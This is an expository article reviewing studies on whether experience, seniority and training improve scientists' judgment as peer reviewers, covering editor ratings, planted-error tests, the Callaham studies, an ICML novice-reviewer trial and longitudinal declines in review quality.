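# Whether experience and training improve scientists' judgment of research

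## What counts as good judgment of research, and how it is measured

Scientists spend a good part of their working lives judging other people's research. They review papers for journals, rank proposals for funding agencies and advise colleagues on which experiments to run. Journals, funders and universities tend to give the more important of these jobs to senior people, assuming that experience and high standing in a field bring better judgment. Researchers have been testing parts of that assumption since the 1980s, most often at medical journals, where editors keep records of how well each reviewer performs.

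If scientists' judgment improves with experience, an editor or a funder can infer it from a curriculum vitae. If it does not, selecting people by seniority uses up scarce time without improving decisions, and testing candidates directly would work better. Laboratories now face the same choice when they need overseers, meaning people who direct, check and accept or reject research done by AI systems.

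Evaluative judgment is the ability to tell good research from bad. Its three main forms are finding flaws in a finished paper, ranking research proposals, and predicting the result of a particular experiment. Skill at one does not necessarily carry over to the others. For example, a reader who is good at spotting faulty control groups may be poor at judging which proposals will lead to useful results.

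### Experience, seniority, training and subject expertise

In everyday use, the phrase "experienced scientist" combines several attributes that a study has to distinguish. Suppose a cardiologist, Dr Marsh, has reviewed some 300 papers over 25 years and is a full professor with many highly cited papers. The reviewing is experience, meaning time or volume of practice, while the professorship and citations reflect seniority, meaning standing in the field. Seniority usually comes with experience, but a gifted 35-year-old can be a full professor, and a clinician at a small hospital can review for decades without becoming one.

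Marsh has never taken a course in reviewing, worked under a mentor or received written comments on a report, and so has no training, in the sense of a deliberate attempt to improve judgment. Subject expertise means knowledge of the particular topic under review. When a journal sends Marsh a paper that uses machine learning to read heart scans, Marsh has partial subject expertise at best, whatever Marsh's other credentials, because Marsh knows about hearts but not about machine learning.

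Marsh also lacks outcome feedback, which is information about whether a judgment turned out to be correct. Journals rarely tell reviewers when a paper they approved later fails to replicate. Without this feedback, long practice may teach reviewers what editors like but little about how to judge research correctly.

### Editors' ratings of reviews

Most studies of reviewers use a review quality score, which an editor gives each review after reading it, usually from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) describes the scale used at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where 1 and 2 are unsatisfactory, 3 is satisfactory, 4 is superior and 5 is outstanding, or "hard to improve". The editor combines six defined components into this single score.

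Four researchers and three editors devised the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), a questionnaire for rating separate aspects of a reviewer's report, for use at the medical journal *The BMJ*. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) reprints its seven specific items. These cover whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the question and the originality of the paper, identified the strengths and weaknesses of the method, made useful comments on the writing and tables, was constructive, supported the comments with examples from the paper, and discussed the authors' interpretation of the results. The editor marks each item from 1 to 5, and in version 3.2 adds an overall rating. Some versions also rate tone, from "abusive" to "courteous". The raters in *Are reviewers suggested by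 authors as good as those chosen by editors?* averaged the seven specific items, left tone out of the total, and treated a difference of 0.4 points as large enough to matter to an editor.

None of these items measures whether the reviewer's verdict was right. A reviewer who recommends a fatally flawed trial in thorough, constructive and well-referenced prose can score well on nearly all of them, unless the editor notices the flaw. In *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, Superchi, González and colleagues (2019) found 24 rating tools in biomedical research, none of which defined quality. Of the 18 tools with several items, 11 covered how detailed the reviewer's comments were and only one covered comments on statistical methods. *Development of ARCADIA* describes a newer tool built on that survey and defines a good report as one that helps editors decide fairly and helps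 authors improve the manuscript. That is a sensible goal for a journal, but editors and authors can find a report helpful even when it is mistaken.

Ratings also depend on features unrelated to quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary or pasting in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to read either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a 7-point scale and the originals 3.73. Meta-reviewers, who oversee the other reviewers at the conference, also rated the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points. This could distort comparisons by seniority, because a busy professor who writes six accurate lines may score below a student who writes three pages. Authors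 were even worse judges, rating reviews that recommended rejecting their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, even when the reviews were similar in length and outsiders rated them similar in quality.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, largely replace human raters with scores computed from the text of the review, such as counts of requests to the authors and of explicit references to sections or figures. Their combined score correlates with human ratings at 0.5 to 0.8. It is therefore an easier-to-obtain substitute for the ratings, but neither measures whether the reviewer was correct.

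### How far editors agree with one another

Two editors who read the same review often give it different scores. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. Suppose two editors each call 80 percent of reviews acceptable. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 84 percent of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, researchers use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores, so 3 and 4 count as a much smaller disagreement than 1 and 5.

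In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) had pairs of *BMJ* editors score the same reports on the RQI's overall item, which these editors use routinely. Agreement within the three pairs, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.53, 0.50 and 0.49. Other published figures vary considerably around this level. Superchi and colleagues list 0.83 for version 3.2 of the RQI and between 0.38 and 0.67 for the items of version 4, while Kowalczuk and colleagues' two raters mostly reached about 0.4 or slightly more. When those raters settled on criteria in advance for another journal, their agreement rose on six of eight items but remained moderate. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* attributes such disagreement partly to differences in raters' experiences, values and priorities.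 If so, clearer instructions will reduce it but not eliminate it.

The scores partly reflect who wrote the review. In a 1998 study in *JAMA*, Callaham analysed 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers and computed intraclass correlations, which rise from 0 towards 1 as scores within a group become more alike. The correlation was 0.44 for reviews by the same reviewer, 0.24 for reviews rated by the same editor and 0.12 for reviews of the same manuscript. Callaham attributed 20 percent of the variation in scores to the reviewer, but an intraclass correlation is usually interpreted as the share itself, so the figure would be 44 percent.

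Noise of this size can hide real differences. By a standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If experience truly correlated with review quality at 0.30, and a single editor's rating had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.21 on average. Averaging two editors' scores, as Rohmann and colleagues did, raises the reliability to about 0.67 and the expected correlation to 0.24. So a weak correlation does not prove that experience is irrelevant, but a near-zero correlation in a large study makes a strong effect unlikely.

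Researchers also measure inter-rater agreement on the papers themselves, but it is easy to read too much into the results. Reviewers will agree if they learned the same mistaken rule or, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, if they lazily give everything the median score. Disagreement doesn't necessarily show poor judgment either. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* explains that editors commonly pick reviewers with different backgrounds, so a specialist in qualitative methods may reach a different verdict from a specialist in doctor-patient communication because each looked at a different aspect of the paper.

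### Planted-error tests

A planted-error test comes closer to measuring whether a reviewer is right, because the experimenter knows which errors were planted. The experimenter adds a set number of errors to a manuscript, sends it out for review and counts how many each reviewer reports. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found no more than three of the major ones. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used manuscripts with ten errors each, created by deliberately breaking published guidelines on how to report each type of study, which ties the errors to an outside standard.

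Editors tend to give higher ratings to reviewers who find more flaws. When Callaham sent a fictitious manuscript to 124 reviewers, the number of flaws they reported correlated at 0.53 with their average rating from editors, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The two measures share about 28 percent of their variation, so an editor's rating is a usable but imprecise measure of the ability to find flaws. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance or agreed with the editor's final decision was a poor predictor of both their rating and the number of flaws they reported.

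Counting the planted errors a reviewer finds is also an imperfect measure, because it does not penalize false alarms. A reviewer who objects to everything will find many of the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds a clean copy of each paper to detect them, and grades every planted error as subtle, clear or blatant. The score also depends on which errors are planted. The seven errors that no AI system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions, made by deleting information from the paper, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors match the mix in real papers.

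Error counts can also underrate reviewers who stop listing errors once they have found enough to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, unaware that it was a test, and had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to say more on request. That review would score at most three out of eight, although its verdict was sound. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers had done the same. Stopping early probably does not explain low counts in general, since in the trial by Schroter and colleagues the reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not.

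### Forecasts and later outcomes

Forecast accuracy is how close a prediction comes to what the experiment finds. When the prediction is a probability, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A scientist who gives a replication an 80 percent chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. The method needs many forecasts from each person, because a single forecast can be right by luck, and it covers only experiments that are run. A scientist can also predict results well but be poor at judging which questions deserve an experiment.

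Ranking proposals is the hardest form of judgment to score, because nobody learns what most of the rejected proposals would have produced. Researchers instead measure how much panel members agree, how often the funded work was cited, or whether an independent team could replicate it. Replication tests more directly whether a finding is true, but a true finding can still fail to replicate if the attempt was too small or departed from the original method.

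Judgment is somewhat easier to check at journals than at funders, because papers that one journal rejects often appear elsewhere. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* compares editors' decisions with the articles' later impact and counts 71 percent of submissions as correctly sorted, even though the reviewers' inter-rater reliability was low. Disagreement among reviewers is therefore not proof of bad decisions. However, citations are a rough proxy for quality. They take time to accumulate and, as Kuznetsov and colleagues note, depend on publicity and the popularity of the topic. Acceptance by a prominent journal may itself attract citations, in which case the editors' decision partly causes the impact used to judge it.

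### Comparing reviewers and following one reviewer over time

Callaham and Tercier compared reviewers with one another to see whether the more experienced ones scored higher. Rohmann and colleagues scored the same people before and after a course. Both designs can provide evidence about experience, but only measuring the same person more than once can show that anyone improved.

Experienced and inexperienced reviewers can differ in skill even if no individual has changed. Suppose a journal drops its weakest reviewers each year. After a decade, its long-serving reviewers will outscore the newcomers, even if none of them has improved. The bias can also run the other way. If older reviewers studied before their field took statistics seriously, they may score below younger colleagues even if none of them has declined.

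Following one reviewer over time controls for stable traits such as talent and early education, but not for differences in papers' difficulty, drift in editors' standards, or what reviewers learn outside the study. Rohmann and colleagues randomized which manuscripts the students reviewed before and after the course, and hid from the editors which reports came first. They had no control group, so they still had to assume that the students would not have changed without the course.

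Range restriction complicates comparisons between people further. It is the weakening of a measured relationship when everyone in the study has already passed a selection. Take eight invented reviewers:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average review score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Across all eight reviewers, experience and score correlate at 0.67. If the journal drops everyone who scores below 3, reviewers A, B and D leave, and the correlation among the remaining five is −0.03, practically zero. The correlation disappears because the low scorers were mostly beginners, even though nobody's judgment has changed.

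*Annals of Emergency Medicine* selects its reviewers in much this way. Callaham and Tercier report that the journal stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, and only 189 of the 2,856 reviews they studied, under 7 percent, scored that low. Even if experience predicts little within such a pool, it might predict more among scientists at large. For an editor choosing from the pool, the figure measured within it is the relevant one, because everyone there has already shown that they can do the job. An institution that appoints reviewers or overseers without such screening can less easily apply that figure to its own choices.

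## Whether senior and experienced reviewers write better reviews

When Callaham and Tercier set out to predict review quality from reviewers' backgrounds, they found only four earlier studies that had tried. All four used editors' ratings at medical journals, and senior reviewers did not do better than junior ones in any of them.

### Four early studies at medical journals

Stossel published the first study in 1985, using a year of reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. Editors graded the reviews on a three-point scale, and Stossel compared the grades with each reviewer's academic rank and reputation as a leader in the field. According to Callaham and Tercier's summary, high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders had the lowest proportion of good reviews and refused the most requests to review. Stossel did not say how the editors decided who was a leader, so that part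 of the comparison is hard to interpret.

Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, studied 201 reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. An editor who did not know the reviewer's identity graded each review from 1 to 5, and 43 percent of the reviewers earned a 4 or 5, which counted as good. In a statistical model, reviewers had an 87 percent chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top academic institution, were well known to the editor who chose them, and did not know who had written the manuscript, compared with a 7 percent chance if they had none of these characteristics.

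Youth accounts for only part of that gap. Together, the four characteristics raise the chance from 7 percent to 87 percent, which multiplies the odds by roughly 89, from about 0.075 to about 6.7. If each contributed equally, each would multiply the odds by about 3, and having just one of the four would raise a reviewer's chance from 7 percent to 19 percent. One of the four was receiving a manuscript without the authors' names, which is not a trait of the reviewer. The data came from a randomized trial by McNutt, Evans and colleagues (1990), *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, which sent such a copy to one of each manuscript's two reviewers. Reviews of the anonymous copies averaged 3.5 and the others 3.1. Only 4 percent of reviewers, or about eight people, had all four characteristics, so the 87 percent figure depends mostly on the model.

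Reviewers of higher academic rank were slightly less likely to write good reviews. The share who did was 37 percent among full professors, 39 percent among associate professors and 51 percent among assistant professors and fellows. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), and it disappeared once Evans and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Publishing a lot, holding a leadership position or sitting on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not predict good reviews either.

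In 1998 Black and colleagues reported on the reviewers of 420 manuscripts at *The BMJ*, where four editors rated the reviews. Reviewers under 40 scored higher, as did those with training in epidemiology or statistics, while academic post, publication record and membership of a funding body or editorial board made no detectable difference. Age and statistical training together explained only 2 percent of the variance in quality, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, an editor who used the reviewers' age and training to guess which of two randomly chosen reviews was better would therefore be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

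An early analysis of the same trial suggested a much larger effect of age. In an abstract in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), van Rooyen, Black and colleagues report that scores fell by one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50 and then levelled off. (Their printed conclusion says older reviewers were better, which contradicts their own results and is presumably a slip.) A fall that steep would normally explain far more than 2 percent of the variance, so the completed study deserves more weight. They also measured how many papers each reviewer refereed a year, which most of the other studies did not, and found no detectable effect on quality.

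Kliewer, Freed and colleagues (2005), in *Reviewing the reviewers*, compared questionnaire answers from 714 reviewers at the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, a radiology journal, with their average scores from editors. Younger reviewers and those at academic institutions scored higher, but academic rank and years of reviewing were not significantly related to the score. With 714 people, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to produce the p-value of 0.001 reported for age, although Kliewer and colleagues call that correlation strong. For years of reviewing, the p-value of 0.26 implies a correlation of only about 0.04, and a true correlation much above 0.12 would be hard to reconcile with it. Punctuality also counted towards the score, so a prompt reviewer could outscore a more perceptive but slower one.

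### Reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*

Callaham and Tercier studied far more reviews. They surveyed the 430 permanent reviewers who had completed at least one review for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2002 and 2005, and 306 returned usable answers. Those 306 had written 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts, and 32 editors had rated the reviews under the journal's usual system. The reviewers were on average 15.7 years past residency (the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States), and 61 percent were associate or full professors.

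The survey covered the type of hospital where each reviewer worked and their seniority and experience, including academic rank, years since residency, work for other journals, grant review and editorial board membership. Reviewers also reported whether they had led a funded research project, served on an institutional review board (a committee that approves research on human subjects), had formal training in critical appraisal, or earned a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

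Callaham and Tercier then made two comparisons. The first separated acceptable reviews (scores of 3 to 5) from unacceptable ones (1 or 2), which would matter most to a small journal that struggles to find reviewers. The second separated excellent reviews (4 or 5) from satisfactory ones (3), which would matter more to a journal with plenty of applicants. The table gives the main results as odds ratios, adjusted for the other characteristics. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means reviewers with the characteristic had better odds of the higher grade.

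| Characteristic | Acceptable rather than unacceptable | Excellent rather than satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has reviewed grant applications | 1.89 | No significant effect |
| Sits on an editorial board | No significant effect | 1.79 |
| Serves on an institutional review board | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Ten years or less since training | No significant effect | No significant effect |
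| Academic rank | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Led a funded research project | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Formal training in critical appraisal | No significant effect | No significant effect |

An odds ratio can look larger than the difference it describes. If 92 percent of reviews from other hospitals were acceptable, a ratio of 1.85 would mean that between 95 and 96 percent of those from university-run hospitals were. For editorial board members, the ratio of 1.79 would mean that if 70 percent of other people's satisfactory-or-better reviews were excellent, about 81 percent of theirs would be. That difference is more useful, but journals have good reason to invite their best reviewers onto their boards, so membership may be a result of good reviewing rather than a cause. Neither Evans and colleagues nor Black and colleagues found any benefit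 from board membership.

Some of these results may also be chance. With about ten characteristics and two comparisons, roughly one in twenty tests would reach significance even if none of the characteristics mattered. The result for institutional review boards is particularly doubtful, because Callaham and Tercier describe it as a nonsignificant trend elsewhere in the paper. Working at a university is the most consistent predictor across all the studies, but it reveals little about a reviewer's experience or seniority.

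Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did better in both comparisons before any adjustment, with odds ratios of 1.66 and 1.31. The second ratio would result, for example, if 77 percent of their reviews were excellent, compared with 72 percent of other reviewers' reviews. Callaham and Tercier list youth among the significant predictors in their abstract, but not among those they report after adjustment. Younger reviewers may have scored higher partly because of another trait they tended to share, such as working in a university hospital.

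Callaham and Tercier's most informative result is how well all the characteristics together predicted review quality. They tested this with a model based only on reviewers' backgrounds and calculated its area under the curve. If one acceptable and one unacceptable review are drawn at random, this is the probability that the model correctly identifies the acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.52 for acceptable against unacceptable reviews and 0.53 for excellent against satisfactory ones. An editor who chose reviewers by their survey answers would therefore have done only slightly better than one who chose at random.

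The reviewers could still differ in skill. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter responding to the study, asked whether a reviewer who has written one good review is likely to write another, as editors who keep a list of trusted reviewers assume. Callaham's correlations from the same journal suggest these editors are right. An earlier analysis by Callaham and Waeckerle, in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of reviews by the same person. If scores follow a bell curve, an editor who compared two reviewers by one past rating each would correctly predict which will write the better next review about 63 percent of the time, which is better than the editor could do with everything in the survey.

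In the study by Evans and colleagues, reviewers who were well known to the editor were more likely to write good reviews. Editors' memory of past work may also explain this finding. Favouritism in the grading is an unlikely explanation, because the editor who graded the reviews did not know who had written them.

### Novices at machine-learning conferences

Large machine-learning conferences need thousands of reviewers each year and recruit many of them from among students, which makes it possible to compare experienced reviewers with people who have hardly reviewed at all. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that recruited such people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers invited master's students and junior PhD students, nearly all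 from five leading American universities, to review one unpublished paper each, and 134 did. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert then assessed the reviews, and the organizers invited the 52 students who wrote the best ones to review for the conference.

Of the 52 novices, only 37 percent had ever reviewed a paper, and only 12 percent met ICML's usual minimum for volunteer reviewers, which was two papers at leading venues and some experience reviewing for one. Each novice reviewed about three submissions, as an extra fourth reviewer. Meta-reviewers, who did not know which reviewers were novices, graded about three-quarters of the reviews, giving 1 if a review failed to meet expectations, 2 if it met them and 3 if it exceeded them. The 111 graded reviews by novices averaged 2.26, and those by the main pool of about 3,000 reviewers averaged 2.08. That difference is equivalent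 to raising 18 reviews in every 100 by one grade.

The result shows that students with little or no experience can write reviews that satisfy senior colleagues, but not that inexperience helped them. The organizers had chosen the best 39 percent of the students who completed the trial, while the experienced reviewers had not been tested this way. The novices also had a senior researcher to consult, examples of how to lead a discussion, and more reminders than other reviewers. Many of their first drafts commented on the authors instead of the paper, and the organizers asked them to correct this, so some of the graded reviews were second attempts. They had an average of 3.0 papers each, compared with 5.4 in the main pool, and their papers matched their interests more closely. They may also have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment. Their reviews were two-thirds longer,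 and the padding experiment by Goldberg and colleagues showed that evaluators reward length even when it adds nothing.

The trial provides a cleaner comparison, although Stelmakh and colleagues do not emphasize it. All 134 students worked under the same conditions and without mentoring, and the assessors could not see their records. About 36 percent of the students had reviewed before. The organizers selected about 40 percent of this group and 38 percent of the others, so a little earlier practice apparently gave no advantage. However, the sample was small and even the experienced students were beginners by journal standards, so the comparison cannot show what 20 years of reviewing would do.

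Within ICML's main pool, the more senior group did slightly better. The program chairs had invited about two-thirds of these reviewers because they had several years' experience, had reviewed better than average at the previous year's NeurIPS, or were recommended by a meta-reviewer. The rest were volunteers, mostly early in their careers. The invited reviewers averaged 2.11 and the volunteers 2.02. This is the clearest result in favour of seniority in these studies, but the advantage may come from the screening, because two of the three reasons for an invitation concerned the quality of a person's work.

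Stelmakh and colleagues report that the NeurIPS 2020 organizers found the opposite pattern for experience: meta-reviewers rated reviews by people reviewing for a major machine-learning conference for the first time higher than reviews by those who had done it before. The gap was considerably smaller than the one between novices and the main pool at ICML. The organizers did not compare newcomers with veterans from the same institutions, so the newcomers may have come from stronger universities.

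Newcomers may also have worked harder. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into their first reviews and become less engaged at later conferences. NeurIPS also promised free registration to the 8 percent of reviewers with the highest scores, reserved places for the rest of the top 30 percent, and warned that the lowest scorers might not be invited again. A student hoping to attend and build a reputation probably has more to gain from these incentives than an established professor.

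### Other explanations for the missing advantage

Experience could have a real benefit that went undetected because the reviewers studied differed too little in experience, especially at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where none of the reviewers in the study was newly appointed. Callaham and Tercier also left out the journal's senior editorial board members, who may have been among its best senior reviewers.

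However, the same pattern appears at a journal where review quality varied widely. When the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* began rating its reviews, its editors judged 43 percent good or excellent, 33 percent fair and 24 percent poor or extremely poor. Professors could easily have stood out, but Evans and colleagues found no sign that they did. Dropping poor reviewers should also, if anything, make the remaining veterans better on average than newcomers.

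Editors might also send the hardest papers to senior reviewers, whose reviews would then look worse than their skill deserves. None of the medical studies measured how difficult the papers were, but data that Callaham and Waeckerle presented in 1997 put a rough limit on the effect. The manuscript accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in the reviews' scores, which had a standard deviation of 1 point. Senior reviewers' papers would therefore have to be, on average, one standard deviation harder than the typical paper to lower their scores by about 0.35 points. At ICML, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their analysis using only submissions that had a novice reviewer. Novices still scored higher than veterans when both were judging the same papers.

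Lack of time is a more plausible explanation. Stossel's high-status reviewers declined the most requests, and Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated, spend more time on each paper and have fewer competing duties. But the direct evidence is fairly weak. Black and colleagues made time a main focus of their study and found that the hours reviewers said they had spent did not predict review quality. Evans and colleagues found that better reviews took longer, but the relationship disappeared after adjustment. Both studies relied on the hours reviewers remembered or chose to report, which don't measure how closely they read the paper.

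Whether a poor review reflects lack of time or lack of skill matters little to an editor, who receives the same review either way, but it matters much more to an organization that can relieve a senior scientist of other duties. If time is the obstacle, a professor with a free week might review far better than these ratings suggest. None of the studies tested this by giving senior reviewers extra time.

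Senior reviewers may also write shorter reports without noticing fewer problems. In the largest comparison, *Measuring the developmental function of peer review*, Garcia-Costa, Squazzoni and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million reports for 740 Elsevier journals by computer. They counted words associated with ten topics, such as methods, statistics and limitations, and estimated seniority from the years since a reviewer's first publication. Reports by junior reviewers scored about 8 percent higher. But a shorter report has fewer chances to include the listed words, so brevity alone lowers the score. Garcia-Costa and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may be more concise or have less time, or that junior reviewers may be trying to impress editors who will later handle their own papers.

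### Separating age, rank and practice

Age, rank and years of practice usually increase together, but the studies that measured them separately found different results for each. Younger reviewers tended to score somewhat higher at all four journals that recorded age or years since training, although at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* the advantage was clear only before adjustment. Rank had no significant relationship with review quality at any of the four. Practice has been studied least. The best evidence comes from Kliewer and colleagues, who found a near-zero correlation between review quality and years of reviewing, and from the early *BMJ* result for papers refereed per year. Both results make a large benefit from practice unlikely at those journals, but neither rules out a small one.

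Younger reviewers may also do better because of when they trained rather than their age. Formal courses do not seem to explain the whole difference, since the early *BMJ* analysis still found an effect of age after adjusting for training in epidemiology or statistics. Individual reviewers may also get worse over time. The Scholarly Kitchen's *That Certain Age* (2011) describes a long-term study that found a small decline in performance.

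A single quality score can also miss differences in what reviewers are good at. Stelmakh and colleagues reject the idea that novices could replace experienced reviewers, and suggest that junior reviewers might check technical details such as proofs while senior ones judge a paper's likely importance. That division of labour is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because the meta-reviewers gave one overall grade based on their own idea of quality.

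Everyone in these comparisons already had substantial scientific or medical training. The least experienced were graduate students in machine learning at leading universities, reviewing papers in their own field. The results therefore concern what more years and higher rank add to such training, and they give no reason to think that someone without it could review equally well.

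## Whether individual reviewers improve over the years

The main study to follow the same reviewers for years is *Longitudinal Trends in the Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers*, published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 2011 by Michael Callaham, then the journal's editor-in-chief, and Charles McCulloch, a biostatistician. They analysed the ratings that 84 editors gave to 14,808 reviews by 1,499 reviewers over 14 years. Ratings fell over time for 92 percent of the reviewers and rose for the other 8 percent.

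Despite this fall, the journal's average score stayed at about 3.6. Davis, a publishing consultant, explains that new recruits arrived with higher scores than the reviewers who left.

### How the model estimates each reviewer's slope

A reviewer's slope is the change in their score per year. The obvious way to find it is to draw a straight line through each person's scores, but the average reviewer had only about ten, and they came from editors who graded differently. Callaham and McCulloch therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which fits all the reviewers and editors at once. In simplified form:

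score = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i) × t + e_j + noise

Here a is the average reviewer's starting score, and a_i is how far reviewer i starts above or below it. The average change per year is b, and b_i is how much reviewer i's yearly change differs from that average. The variable t is the number of years since the first review, e_j is editor j's leniency, and noise covers everything else, including how hard the manuscript was to review.

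The model estimates all these terms together, but the adjustment for editors can be shown on its own. Suppose one editor rates reviewers 0.3 points higher than other editors rate the same people, on average, and another rates them 0.3 points lower. If a reviewer gets 3.9 from the lenient editor in 1998 and 3.3 from the strict one in 2004, the raw scores fall by 0.6. After the model adjusts for each editor's leniency or strictness, both scores are 3.6, so there is no decline.

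Next, the model fits a line through the reviewer's adjusted scores and pulls its slope towards the average slope of all the reviewers. This pull, called shrinkage, is strongest for people with few reviews, because a few scores are weak evidence of a trend. The model also allows for trends in each editor's ratings (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*).

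### A decline that is very common and very small

The average slope was −0.04 points a year, with a confidence interval of −0.042 to −0.039 according to Houry and colleagues. Callaham and McCulloch took half a point as the smallest change that matters to an editor. The average reviewer would take 12.5 years to lose that much (0.5 / 0.04). Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers, quotes the study's figures for how long different reviewers would take. The middle column shows these times as slopes.

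| Years to lose half a point | Points lost per year | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | More than 0.10 | 3% |
| 5 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 35% |
| 10 to 15 | 0.033 to 0.05 | 28% |
| 15 to 20 | 0.025 to 0.033 | 12% |
| 20 or more | 0.025 or less | 22% |

The fastest-declining reviewer, who lost about 0.16 points a year, would take 3.2 years to drop half a point. The figures fit a bell curve with a mean of −0.04 points a year and a standard deviation of about 0.03, which would put roughly 9 percent of reviewers above zero, close to the 8 percent who improved.

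The share of reviewers who decline doesn't show how much they decline. If every reviewer lost a thousandth of a point a year, 100 percent would be declining and no editor would notice. Callaham seems not to have noticed the real decline while running the journal. Replying to García-Doval in 2007, Callaham wrote that good reviewers generally stay good for many years and that only "a modest proportion" deteriorate. That is compatible with the later finding that 92 percent of reviewers declined, because a reviewer who slips from 4.0 to 3.8 over five years is still a good reviewer. Reviewers with above-average scores also declined at about half the rate of those with below-average scores.

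The small number of reviewers who improved is a bigger problem for the belief that judgment grows with practice. Callaham presented early results at a conference in 2009. Marginal Revolution's *Referees get worse as they age* (2009) quoted a *Nature* report in which he said there were too few improvers to study. Callaham estimated that the improvers as a group would need 25 years to improve enough for an editor to notice, according to Science News' *Peer review*.

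### Statistical artefacts

Shrinkage probably inflates the 92 percent figure. Suppose a reviewer writes two reviews a year apart and scores 3, then 4. Two scores are such weak evidence of a trend that the model's estimate of the reviewer's slope would be very close to the average, −0.04. If Callaham and McCulloch counted decliners from the model's slopes, as researchers normally do, they would have counted this reviewer as getting worse even though the score rose by a whole point.

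Ten reviews are too few to measure one reviewer's trend precisely. The spread and consistency of ratings in Callaham's earlier studies of the journal imply that one reviewer's scores vary by about 0.75 points from review to review. With one review a year for ten years, the uncertainty in that reviewer's slope is about 0.08 points a year, twice the average decline. If every reviewer had a record like this, the true slopes would have to vary considerably more than the model's estimates, and only about three-quarters of reviewers would really be declining. The rest would be improving by about 0.03 points a year on average, which is still too slow for an editor to notice within a decade. This calculation is rough because some people wrote far more reviews than others. It doesn't change the average slope, because shrinkage moves individual estimates towards the average without moving the average.

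Regression to the mean could exaggerate the average decline. Some newcomers score high on their first review by luck, and unlucky ones may not be asked back, so those who stay will tend to start above their usual level and then fall to it. If the journal dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of newcomers after one review, luck would raise the first scores of those who remained by about 0.11 points. This would add only 0.006 points a year to the measured decline of a reviewer with ten yearly reviews. For a reviewer with five, it would add 0.022 points a year, about half the average decline, but short records count for less in the average. The journal also kept using many of its low scorers, often for their specialized knowledge, so the real effect was probably smaller.

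The Scholarly Kitchen's *An old age problem among reviewers* (2009) raises a related possibility, that editors rate unfamiliar reviewers generously to encourage them and are less impressed the second or third time. Like regression to the mean, this would produce an early drop and then a plateau, so reviewers with short records should have the steepest slopes. Callaham and McCulloch found that the rate of decline was unrelated to length of service, but shrinkage pulls the slopes of short records towards the average and could hide such a pattern. New reviewers in the later mentoring trial did have much steeper slopes than −0.04.

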